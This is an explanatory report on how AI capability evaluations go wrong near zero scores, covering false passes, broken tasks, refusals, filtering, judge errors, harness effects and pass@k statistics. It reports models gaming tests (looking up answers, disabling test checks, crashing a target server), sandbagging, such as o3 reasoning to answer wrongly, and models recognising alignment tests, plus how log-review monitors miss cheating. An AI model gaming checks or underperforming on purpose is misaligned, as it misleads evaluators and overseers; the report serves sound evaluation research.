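Counting runs that used a shortcut as failures assumes that the model would never have succeeded without it, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. Discarding them assumes that they were otherwise like the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. In METR's case, discarding them also left several informative long tasks with no data.

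When scores are low, discarding runs in which the model cheated often gives a similar result to counting them as failures. Suppose B has three passes in 50 runs and finds that the model cheated in two of them. B's score is 2% if it counts those two as failures, 2.1% if it discards them and 6% if it accepts them. The first two scores would differ more if the model had cheated in many of the runs.

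Successful cheating seems to be rare on some benchmarks and fairly common on others. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US centre, used an AI tool to search its old records. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at least 0.3% of runs passed because the model had looked up answers or walkthroughs online. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% passed by obtaining newer versions of the code and 0.2% by disabling the checks in the tests. On the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit a specified vulnerability, at least 4.8% of runs passed because the model had crashed the target server with a denial-of-service attack. If the false-pass rate were 4.8%, cheating would account for about 5% of a model's passes if its true success rate were 50%, and 84% if its true success rate were 1%.

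AISI measured attempts at cheating, whether or not they succeeded, so its figures are not comparable with these. Every model it tested on its cyber tasks tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating, whereas results on the impossible benchmarks did show a link between capability and cheating. For now, an evaluator can't infer a model's false-pass rate from its general ability and has to measure it.

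Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark is supposed to predict how a model will perform elsewhere, and that a shortcut may not survive a small change in the environment. They are answering the objection that a success counts however the model achieved it. That objection is stronger in cyber evaluations, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown real hacking skill, though a different skill from the one in the report. If B's model had obtained the string by attacking the evaluation software, B should report that attack separately and not count it as an exploit of the planted flaw.

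### Reviewing the logs

Evaluators find most of this cheating by reading logs, which record a model's instructions, reasoning, commands and results during a run. Asking the model is a poor substitute, because the models AISI questioned did not reliably acknowledge cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Checking only the reasoning that models wrote before acting was also insufficient, because they often cheated without mentioning it there.

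The log of a single run may be too long for anyone to read in full, so evaluators use other models as reviewers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with an oversensitive reviewer, such as one that flags every internet search or every success that differs from the intended solution. People then check the flagged runs and refine the reviewer's instructions. CAISI found that its reviewers became much more reliable when given the intended solutions, and that combining several reviewer models reduced occasional errors. It warns that spot checks may miss cheating because it is infrequent.

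Methods for detecting cheating also need testing. AISI checked its automatic monitor against cases of cheating that people had already found, to estimate how many it missed. This estimate covers only cheating that people can recognise, and AISI treats its results as lower bounds. AISI also manually reads the logs for all of its published capability evaluations, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. The results may still include cheating that neither the monitor nor the staff could recognise.

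False passes are easier to check when a score is low, because there are few passes. B can have an expert read all three of its successful runs in full. False failures are harder to find. Suppose an evaluation has 10 passes and 990 failures, and an expert reads 50 randomly chosen failures without finding a false one. By the formula for zero successes, up to 5.8% of the failures could still be false, or 57 runs, which is nearly six times the number of recorded passes.

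*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, the US centre and elsewhere, recommends sampling both the cases that an automatic reviewer flagged and those it did not. Reading only the flagged cases shows how many were flagged wrongly, but not how many the reviewer missed.

### Broken tasks

A task may be impossible because a file is missing, because the scorer requires something that isn't in the instructions, or because the recorded answer is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which one model acts as an airline's customer service agent and another plays the customer. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

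The benchmark measures reliability, so the reported score is the probability that a model succeeds at a task five times in a row. The average over 13 models was 20.8% on all tasks and 40.0% on the sound ones. Since half the tasks were faulty, the average on those must have been 1.6%. An evaluator with only the faulty tasks would have concluded that the models barely had the capability, even though they did far better on the sound tasks.

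To find the errors, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks on which models succeeded less than 5% of the time and more capable models failed relatively more often. They then had reviewer models judge whether the submitted answers should have passed, and checked each task manually. This search is good at finding tasks that are too hard for the wrong reasons but less likely to find ones that are too easy for the wrong reasons, so the corrected scores may still contain false passes.

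The method also works less well for a capability that is barely present. The evaluator then expects a pass rate below 5% even on a sound task, so such a rate no longer points to a fault. Having a person solve the task in the same environment shows that a solution exists, and a positive control shows that a model can reach it through the harness. Neither check rules out a scorer that rejects unusual but correct solutions. For example, if the scorer requires a particular log entry and the tested model solves the server task by an unforeseen route that doesn't produce that entry, the scorer will record the success as a failure.

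### Refusals and silent filtering

A model trained to avoid harm may refuse to attack a server even in a test. The refusal is a valid result for a claim about the product that users receive, but a false failure for a claim about what the model can do. This matters because an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

Dubois and colleagues found refusals when they investigated unexpectedly low scores on Cybench. In some logs the model called a key step too dangerous, or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in varied language and sometimes drift away from the task without saying so. The researchers therefore built a model-based reviewer that distinguishes four cases: an earnest attempt, some refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an explicit refusal, and persistent refusal with no attempt.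 An evaluator who investigates only unexpected scores will not look for refusals when a model that was expected to be incapable scores near zero.

Evaluators can avoid many refusals by testing a version of the model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI gave METR what METR calls a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one. Even with such a version, it may be hard to tell whether a weak attempt reflects reluctance or inability.

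A provider may also run filters outside the model that remove a reply before the evaluator receives it, leaving no text in the log as a refusal would. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. In one test, a second model pressed for increasingly hazardous help over five-round conversations. Three of Anthropic's Claude models returned an empty reply, with no error message, in 68% to 79% of these exchanges. Jin and colleagues think this points to filtering by the provider rather than a failure to generate text, but they could observe only the replies they received.

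How empty replies are scored greatly changes the result. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 99.6 out of 100 for resisting misuse when empty replies counted as refusals, but 23.7 when conversations with only empty replies counted as zero. The true resistance of the model behind the filter could be anywhere between those two scores.

The paper's multiple-choice knowledge test counts an empty or unreadable reply as wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 got over 78% right on this test, so at most about a fifth of its replies can have been empty. But filtering can hide a weak capability. On the 100-question test in the first section, the cut-off was 33 correct answers, and a model with a true accuracy of 40.5% was just strong enough to be detected reliably. If a filter removed 30% of that model's replies at random, it would score about 28, below the cut-off. With the same filter, a model that only guesses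 would score 17 or 18, so a score well below chance is a warning sign of filtering.

Evaluators can count the empty replies and report two scores, one with those questions marked wrong and one with them left out. Leaving them out only partly fixes the problem, because a filter probably removes answers to the most hazardous questions, which evaluators care about most. A filter that substituted a harmless answer would leave no empty replies to count.

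### Errors of automatic judges

A program can't check an open-ended answer about laboratory work by simply comparing two strings, so evaluators often have another model judge the answer against written criteria. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as their judge. To test it, they had three experts score 50 of the conversations and 50 answers to hazardous questions without seeing the judge's scores.

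The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.63. But it rated their practical usefulness for causing harm 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, with an average of 60 compared with the experts' 42. With a pass mark of 50, the average answer would have passed with the judge and failed with the experts. The judge also scored the models' resistance to misuse 23.8 points too high, which makes models look safer, so the same judge can exaggerate a danger in one test and understate it in another.

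Subtracting a constant would not correct these scores. In the test of resistance, the gap between the judge and the experts was 17 points for conversations the judge rated safe and 40 points for those it rated unsafe. The judge also scored hazardous answers from OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other judge models did on average, while the difference for other model families was 1.4 to 2.6 points. False-pass rates can therefore depend on the model being tested, so a single correction for all models could bias comparisons between them. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

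Comparing judges with each other is cheaper than hiring experts, but several judges may share a mistake. Experts also disagree with each other. Their average scores for the hazardous answers ranged from 36 to 46, so there is no agreed verdict on some borderline passes. Fifty expert-scored answers are also too few to measure a false-pass rate of 1% or 2%, for the same reason that 50 blank runs are too few.

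### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a strong result in physics would lead to a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, Apollo created a situation in which the model understood that high scores might lead developers to block its release or remove the capability through further training. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on a third task.

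Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 52% of the samples with this incentive, compared with 0% of the comparison samples without it. A model that recognises a test for sandbagging has a reason to answer honestly in that test, even if it would sandbag in others. The correct answers are good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in Apollo's test, but much weaker evidence that it would not sandbag in an evaluation it did not recognise as a test of honesty.

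The test also relied on questions that the model could nearly always answer, so that any deliberate failure would stand out. On a task where a model succeeds 5% of the time, deliberate failure looks much like ordinary failure. Suppose the model passes five of 100 runs without an incentive to fail and none of 100 runs with one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.059, which narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level even though the model's passes fell to zero. The model's written reasoning could still reveal an intention to fail, but only if the model states it there.

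## How far does the harness move a weak result?

Even if A and B read every log and corrected every scoring error, they could still report 0% and 6%, because their harnesses give the same model different chances of finishing the task. The size of the gap depends on which parts of the harnesses differ and how many steps the task takes.

### How a harness loses a success

A model that could recover the hidden string may still fail because of the software around it. If the prompt doesn't describe the string, the model may come across it and move on. If the tools close the network connection after every command, the model can't carry out an exploit that needs two messages in one session. Context management, which determines how much of the earlier output the model still sees, may discard a password the model found 20 commands ago. If a command times out, the harness may end the run instead of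 retrying the command. A stopping rule can end the run one command before the model would have reached the string. Answer extraction fails if the code accepts only the bare string and the model puts it in quotation marks. Even if all of this works, the model provider, the company that hosts the model, may return an error or half a reply.

Prompts, answer extraction and providers can spoil the result on a single question. Tools, context management, retries and stopping rules matter mostly in tasks with many steps.

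### Prompts and answer extraction

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations. In 24 of these, the harness extracts the answer from text the model writes. These 24 combine six orders of the options with four prompt formats, which differ in details such as whether letters or digits label the options. In the other two, the model writes nothing, and the harness picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, after adjusting for length. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain any differences.

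gemma4-31b had the highest score in the standard configuration, but its accuracy ranged from 30.6% to 88.6% across configurations. Guessing gives 25%, so the usual correction suggests that the model answered 7.5% of the questions without guessing in its worst configuration and 85% in its best. The lowest scores of three other models from the same family were between 28% and 31%. With 3,679 questions, even these scores are clearly above chance. But on the 100-question test in the first section, a model with an accuracy of 30.6% would score below the cut-off of 33 correct answers about two times in three.

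The method of reading the answer mattered most. On average, the models got 31% of the questions right under both methods, compared with 40% in every prompt format and 60% in every order of the options. Parupudi regards all 26 configurations as equally defensible because each appears in published evaluations, but an evaluator who wants to know what a chat model can do at its best has good reason to let it write an answer. The low scores also come from models that do well in other configurations, so the experiment shows that a harness can make a strong capability look weak, but gives little evidence of how much scores vary when a capability is weak.

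Prompts seem to matter less for models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports in its post *Why benchmarking is hard* that OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, across different prompts and sampling settings. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much within a single implementation.

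### Faults at the provider

Epoch AI also ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers. If a question returned an error, Epoch AI retried it up to three times and then counted it as a failure. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which takes its figures from Epoch AI's chart, GLM-4.6 scored from about 80% to below 40% across 15 providers. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, some sent empty or truncated replies, and some applied a lower token limit than they advertised. One provider didn't receive the setting for how long the model should reason, so its results were the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted errors as failures only for this comparison. For the scores on its own benchmark pages, it normally makes sure that no errors remain.

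GLM-4.6 is far from the detection limit on this test, but the same faults would distort a weak result more. If a provider spoils half of the runs at random, a success rate of 6% becomes 3%, and the chance of no passes in 20 runs rises from 29% to 54%. A low token limit may be worse, because it cuts off the longest answers, and a model that can barely solve a problem may need a long answer.

Faults also accumulate in long tasks. If 1% of requests to the model fail independently and the harness doesn't retry them, only 37% of runs with 100 requests complete all their requests. If the harness retries each failed request once, and retries fail independently at the same rate, 99% do.

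### Why long tasks magnify small differences

Suppose the server task takes 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets each step right with probability r. If the steps are independent, the success rate is

p = r³²

The model completes 3.4% of runs when r = 90% and 19.4% when r = 95%. In 20 runs, A would see no passes half the time at 90% and 1.3% of the time at 95%. A harness improvement that adds five percentage points to each step's reliability can therefore determine whether A detects the capability at all. On a one-step task, the same improvement would multiply the success rate by only 1.06. For small changes, the relative change in p is about 32 times the relative change in r.

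(With A's actual harness, the success rate would be zero for any model that needs one command per step, because the harness stops after 30 commands.)

The formula assumes that the chance of success at each step doesn't depend on what happened earlier, and that a single error makes the whole run fail. Real tasks often violate both assumptions. In every row of the table below, the model gets 90% of steps right on average on the first attempt.

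| How errors occur over 32 steps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no recovery | 3.4% |
| The model repairs half of its errors | 19.4% |
| The model can repeat each failed step once | 72.5% |
| 99% reliability in half of the runs, 81% in the others | 36% |
| 95% reliability for 16 steps, then 85% | 3.3% |

Recovery from errors has the largest effect. An agent that reads an error message and tries again can have a good chance of finishing a task that would be almost impossible under the simple formula. The 72.5% figure applies only if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Repeating the step won't help if a missing tool caused the error.

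In the fourth row, the errors share a cause. If the model finds a good plan at the start of half of its runs, the errors concentrate in the other half, and many more runs succeed than the formula predicts. In the last row, the harness begins to discard earlier output halfway through the run. Per-step reliability then falls from 95% to 85%, which lowers the success rate for the whole run from 19.4% to 3.3%.

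### Near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests of general reasoning, has published several near-zero results from long tasks of this kind. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the original scoring. To score a level, the number of actions in a human baseline was divided by the number the model took, and the result was squared and capped at 100%. A model that took ten times as many actions as the baseline got 1%. Later levels counted more, and the first level of a five-level game carried 1/15 of the weight.

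The official ranking uses 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish. At launch in March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.26%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.00%. Solving the first level of one five-level game as efficiently as the baseline adds 0.12 percentage points, which equals the gap between Gemini and Opus. The foundation deliberately makes these introductory levels easy, and random play occasionally solves them. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation had warned that scores below 5% on the previous benchmark were probably noise. That threshold doesn't directly apply to a different scoring formula, but the launch scores were too small to support a ranking.

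Three weeks later, ARC Prize changed the scoring, and the order of the models changed with it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline for each level is now the median human instead of the second-best, because one lucky early choice could determine the second-best result. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not keep an otherwise excellent player below 100%. It called the net effect marginal, at about half a percentage point, but no model had scored that much at launch. Opus 4.6 led the revised ranking with 0.50%.

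The formula squares the ratio, so a 41% higher baseline doubles the score of every level below the cap, and Opus's score did double. But if the baseline had risen equally on every level, Gemini's score would normally have doubled too and kept it ahead. Either the increase differed between the levels the two models solved, some of Gemini's levels were already at the cap, or the foundation ran the models again. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) also lists new versions of 15 games on the same day, but all 15 belong to the public set, which doesn't count towards the ranking.

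The stopping rule can also produce zeros. A full evaluation could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the foundation ends a level when the model has used five times as many actions as people need on average. If people need 10 actions, a model that would have solved the level on its 51st gets no credit. The loss is small under this formula, since a solution that slow would earn less than 4%, but on a benchmark that counted only completed levels, the model would lose full credit for the level.

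The clearest effect of a harness on a score of zero comes from the foundation's own trials. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set. The official setup gives the model no tools and only a short prompt without any strategy. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% in that setup and 97.1% in the specially built Duke harness. In BP35, it scored 0.0% in both.

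The zero on TR87 therefore came from the harness. The zero on BP35 could mean that Opus lacked the capability or that it needed a third harness. BP35 was also harder for people, with 2 of 14 finishing it compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

The foundation concludes that scores from specially built harnesses are a poor measure of general intelligence, because gains on familiar games didn't carry over to new ones. In a safety evaluation, a gain on a single task may still matter, since an attacker can build a harness for that task.

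### What the model remembers between steps

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize reviewed recordings of their games to find out why. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often worked out what an action did but didn't infer a general rule from it, and that they mistook some games for others.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of a later model's difficulty to the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves with brief notes. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 frames within that limit, but one level of the public game VC33 takes around 50 actions.

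OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. These scores reflect both changes, so they don't show how much compaction alone contributed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own programming interface, but comparing one model on the same games is a good way to isolate the harness's effect.

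Sol's 13.3% was already well above zero, so GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, would have been a better test for a weak capability. But OpenAI reports no ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-5.5 with the new settings. OpenAI had found earlier that compaction improved GPT-5.5's results on cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises). An improvement on the puzzle games is therefore plausible, but we can't infer its size from the cyber range results.

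ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features designed by the model's developer, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

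The harness also changed how much the reasoning setting mattered. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize requested, and it was higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a low amount (17.5%). In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. An evaluator who tried only the Standard harness with low reasoning would have greatly underestimated the model. However, Astra's capability is strong by any of these measures, so its scores are evidence about harnesses in general rather than about weak results specifically.

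Many reports, including TNW's own, compared scores from different harnesses, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. They set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

### When the harness does the work

A harness can also turn a failure into a success. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on all public games by replaying human moves, so it would get the same score with any model or without one.

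*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which a model collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness repeated failed requests, fetched all the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude, models from different companies, both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. The harness therefore had a blank rate, as defined in the first section, of nearly 97%. The evaluators could have discovered this by running the harness without a model.

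A separate fault was that the scorer checked the form of the submission instead of its content, so invented records scored as well as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues let the model decide how to handle retries, duplicates and submission, and compared the submitted records with the true ones using the F₁ score, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of true records that the model found. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. In a test with seven models, changing either the harness or the scorer alone was not enough to measure these differences properly.

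The two zeros are directly relevant to weak capabilities, but their meaning is uncertain. A model may have handled the faults badly, or it may have handled them well and then failed to copy out a long list of records. Zhang and colleagues tried an intermediate harness that fetched the pages and wrote the file, so the model only had to decide whether to retry or skip after a fault. The models never chose to skip in 120 runs. Without variation in that decision, more runs could not have shown how much it mattered.

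The paper concludes from this that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model, not the harness, makes all the decisions that the claim covers. If B's harness scanned the server and listed its known flaws automatically, a pass would still show that the model could exploit a flaw, but not that it could find one. B could either have the model find the flaws itself or report the score as a result for the whole system.

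### Comparisons of complete harnesses

The effects are smaller when evaluators compare mature products. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. They used five widely available harnesses and three levels of reasoning, with three attempts at each combination. One model was missing from one harness, which left 53,100 runs in total. Average pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses and from 18.8% to 62.5% across models. They conclude that the choice of harness has little effect.

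The effect of a harness depends on the model. Claude Code had the lowest average of the five harnesses, but it was the best for five models and the worst for five others. Muse Wonder Full passed 38.1% of its runs in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, ranged from 15.1% to 21.3%, a difference of only about six points, but its highest rate was 1.4 times its lowest, compared with 1.2 times for GPT-6 Astra. No model scored close to zero, and all five harnesses are complete products, so ShellBench didn't measure how a minimal harness affects a barely present capability.

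Other comparisons found larger gaps. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. It concludes that harnesses matter more for weaker models, although both models solved more than half of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that switching between the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench, the customer service benchmark from the last section, changed one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1.

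One ShellBench task shows how a harness can change whether a model passes without changing how well it performs the main skill. The model had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that supported its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed, because a run had to meet all nine criteria. Another 331 runs failed only because they didn't name the required files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine runs in the Codex harness and in one of nine in OpenClaw. If the task is used to measure whether a model can choose the right restaurant, those eight Codex runs are false failures.

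## How do repeated attempts and larger budgets change whether a capability appears?

Besides using different harnesses, A and B allowed the model different numbers of attempts (20 and 50) and commands per attempt (30 and 100). Even with a single harness, letting the model try more often or work longer on each attempt can raise a score above zero, and an attacker can do both.

### The chance of at least one pass

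Evaluators describe the effect of repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs at a task passes. If the runs are independent, it follows from the success rate p by the formula used earlier for the detection limit:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% success rate has a pass@10 of 9.6% and a pass@100 of 63%. It needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one pass, as in Kaur's calculation.

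A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. Someone breaking into a server knows at once whether an attempt succeeded, but someone with 100 suggested laboratory protocols, one of them correct, would have to try them in a laboratory to find out which one works.

More attempts also produce more false passes. If the scorer wrongly passes 2% of failed runs, a model without the capability has an 87% chance of at least one recorded pass in 100 runs. An evaluator who reports pass@100 therefore has to read the passing logs before counting the task as solved.

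A company that wants to rely on a model needs to know the probability that all k runs pass, which is pᵏ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) covers both measures. With a success rate of 1%, the chance of five passes in a row is one in ten billion, so a model can be too unreliable to use in a product and still concern a regulator.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

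The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put the observed pass rate into the formula. This gives an answer that is too low on average, because the curve of pass@k against p flattens as p rises, so an underestimate of p lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it. Evaluators usually prefer a formula that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 with OpenAI's Codex model. It takes the n runs the evaluator has made, c of which passed, and calculates what share of all possible groups of k runs contains at least one pass:

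estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For B's three passes in 50 runs, the formula gives a pass@10 of 49.6%, compared with 46.1% from the simple method.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the pass@k formula requires independent runs, and criticises evaluators who apply it to the test cases of a single program. Suppose a program fails one of its ten tests. Any two tests include at least one pass, so the misapplied formula gives a "pass@2" of 100% even though the program is wrong.

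The number of runs also limits k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate of pass@k exists only if n is at least k. Pass@k is a polynomial in p of degree k, and the proof uses Kolmogorov's theorem that n pass-or-fail trials allow unbiased estimates only of polynomials in p of degree n or less. B's 50 runs therefore can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@100, and B would need further assumptions to extrapolate that far.

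An unbiased estimate can be very imprecise. With 100 runs and k = 100, the formula returns 100% if any run passed and 0% if none did. For a success rate of 1%, these estimates average to the correct 63%, but neither is close to it. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making two to four times as many runs as k. But its error calculation averages over all the problems in a benchmark, which isn't possible with a single task. With 100 runs of one task, k = 50 and a success rate of 1%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points around a true value of 39%.

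### What an average over tasks hides

Benchmarks usually report the average success rate over many tasks, which isn't enough to predict how pass@k will grow as k increases. In each row of the table, a model has an average success rate of 1% over 100 tasks.

| Success rates on the 100 tasks | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
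| 10% on ten tasks, 0% on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% on one task, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An attacker with enough attempts could expect to complete 63 of the tasks in the first case and one in the last. If the evaluator runs each task once, both cases produce about one pass in 100 runs. With ten runs per task, the evaluator would expect ten passes in either case, spread over nine or ten tasks in the first and all from one task in the last. Evaluators therefore need to publish the number of passes and runs for each task. Running many tasks once each gives a better estimate of the average, because of the design effect, but doesn't show how the successes are distributed across tasks.

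Real benchmarks lie between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts by Pythia, a family of small open models, at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance across problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates stayed unsolved long after the model had solved the others.

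If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, seven attempts leave under 1% of tasks unsolved on average. If its success rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average rate is the same, but the expected share of unsolved tasks after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Reducing that share to 1% takes 99 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the expected unsolved share follows a similar power law for large k when the distribution of success rates has the right shape near zero, which is where evaluators have the least data.

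The ranking of two models can also depend on k. A model that always solves one task out of 100 and never solves the others scores 1% on pass@1, while a model that solves each task 0.5% of the time scores 0.5%. On pass@100, the first model still scores 1%, but the second scores 39%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training a model with rewards from an automatic answer checker can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, so the paper reports the whole curve, from 1 to 256 attempts.

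### A network attack in 32 steps

More attempts help only if a single attempt has some chance of success, and on long tasks that chance may depend on the token budget. The UK's AISI has published the most detailed evidence on this, using a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which it describes as a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out a 32-step attack ending in a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

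In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completions, by an Anthropic model with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished one attempt in ten, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly and judged it significantly weaker than the most recent leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

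| Model | Completed attacks | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often each model succeeds. The number of steps completed is more informative, particularly for a model that never finishes. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the earlier Mythos checkpoint.

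The token budget had a large effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. OpenAI cites an improvement of "up to 59%" on the same range when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, but doesn't say what the percentage measures. It is probably a relative increase in the average number of steps completed, such as from 10 to 16, because AISI's charts for the range plot that average. It is unlikely to be a rise of 59 percentage points in the completion rate, because a rate based on ten runs can only change by multiples of ten points.

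All of these results come from a network with no active defenders or defensive software, where a model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access, but leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Why a rising score is a lower bound

A run that passes after 8 million tokens would also have passed with a limit of 100 million, because the run ends once the model succeeds. Raising the limit can therefore only add successes, so the success rate at one budget is a lower bound on the rate at any larger budget in the same harness. If the score is still rising when the evaluator stops, that is direct evidence that a larger budget would raise it further.

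The bound applies to the true success rate, which can differ from the observed rate by chance. Three completions in ten attempts therefore support a success rate of at least 7% with a larger budget, rather than at least 30%, because 7% is the lower end of the exact interval.

The argument also assumes that the harness keeps a success once the model has achieved it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the best one. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most of their benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In half of the runs, the harness also told the model whether each answer was correct. Attackers get that kind of feedback from a computer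 they are trying to enter, but for many questions nobody could provide it. It also raises the blank rate, since a model that may keep guessing until it hears "correct" will eventually answer any multiple-choice question. (McFadyen and colleagues removed such questions from the one benchmark that contained them.)

To judge whether a curve has levelled off, they measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

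slope = [score at full budget − score at half budget] / log₁₀ 2

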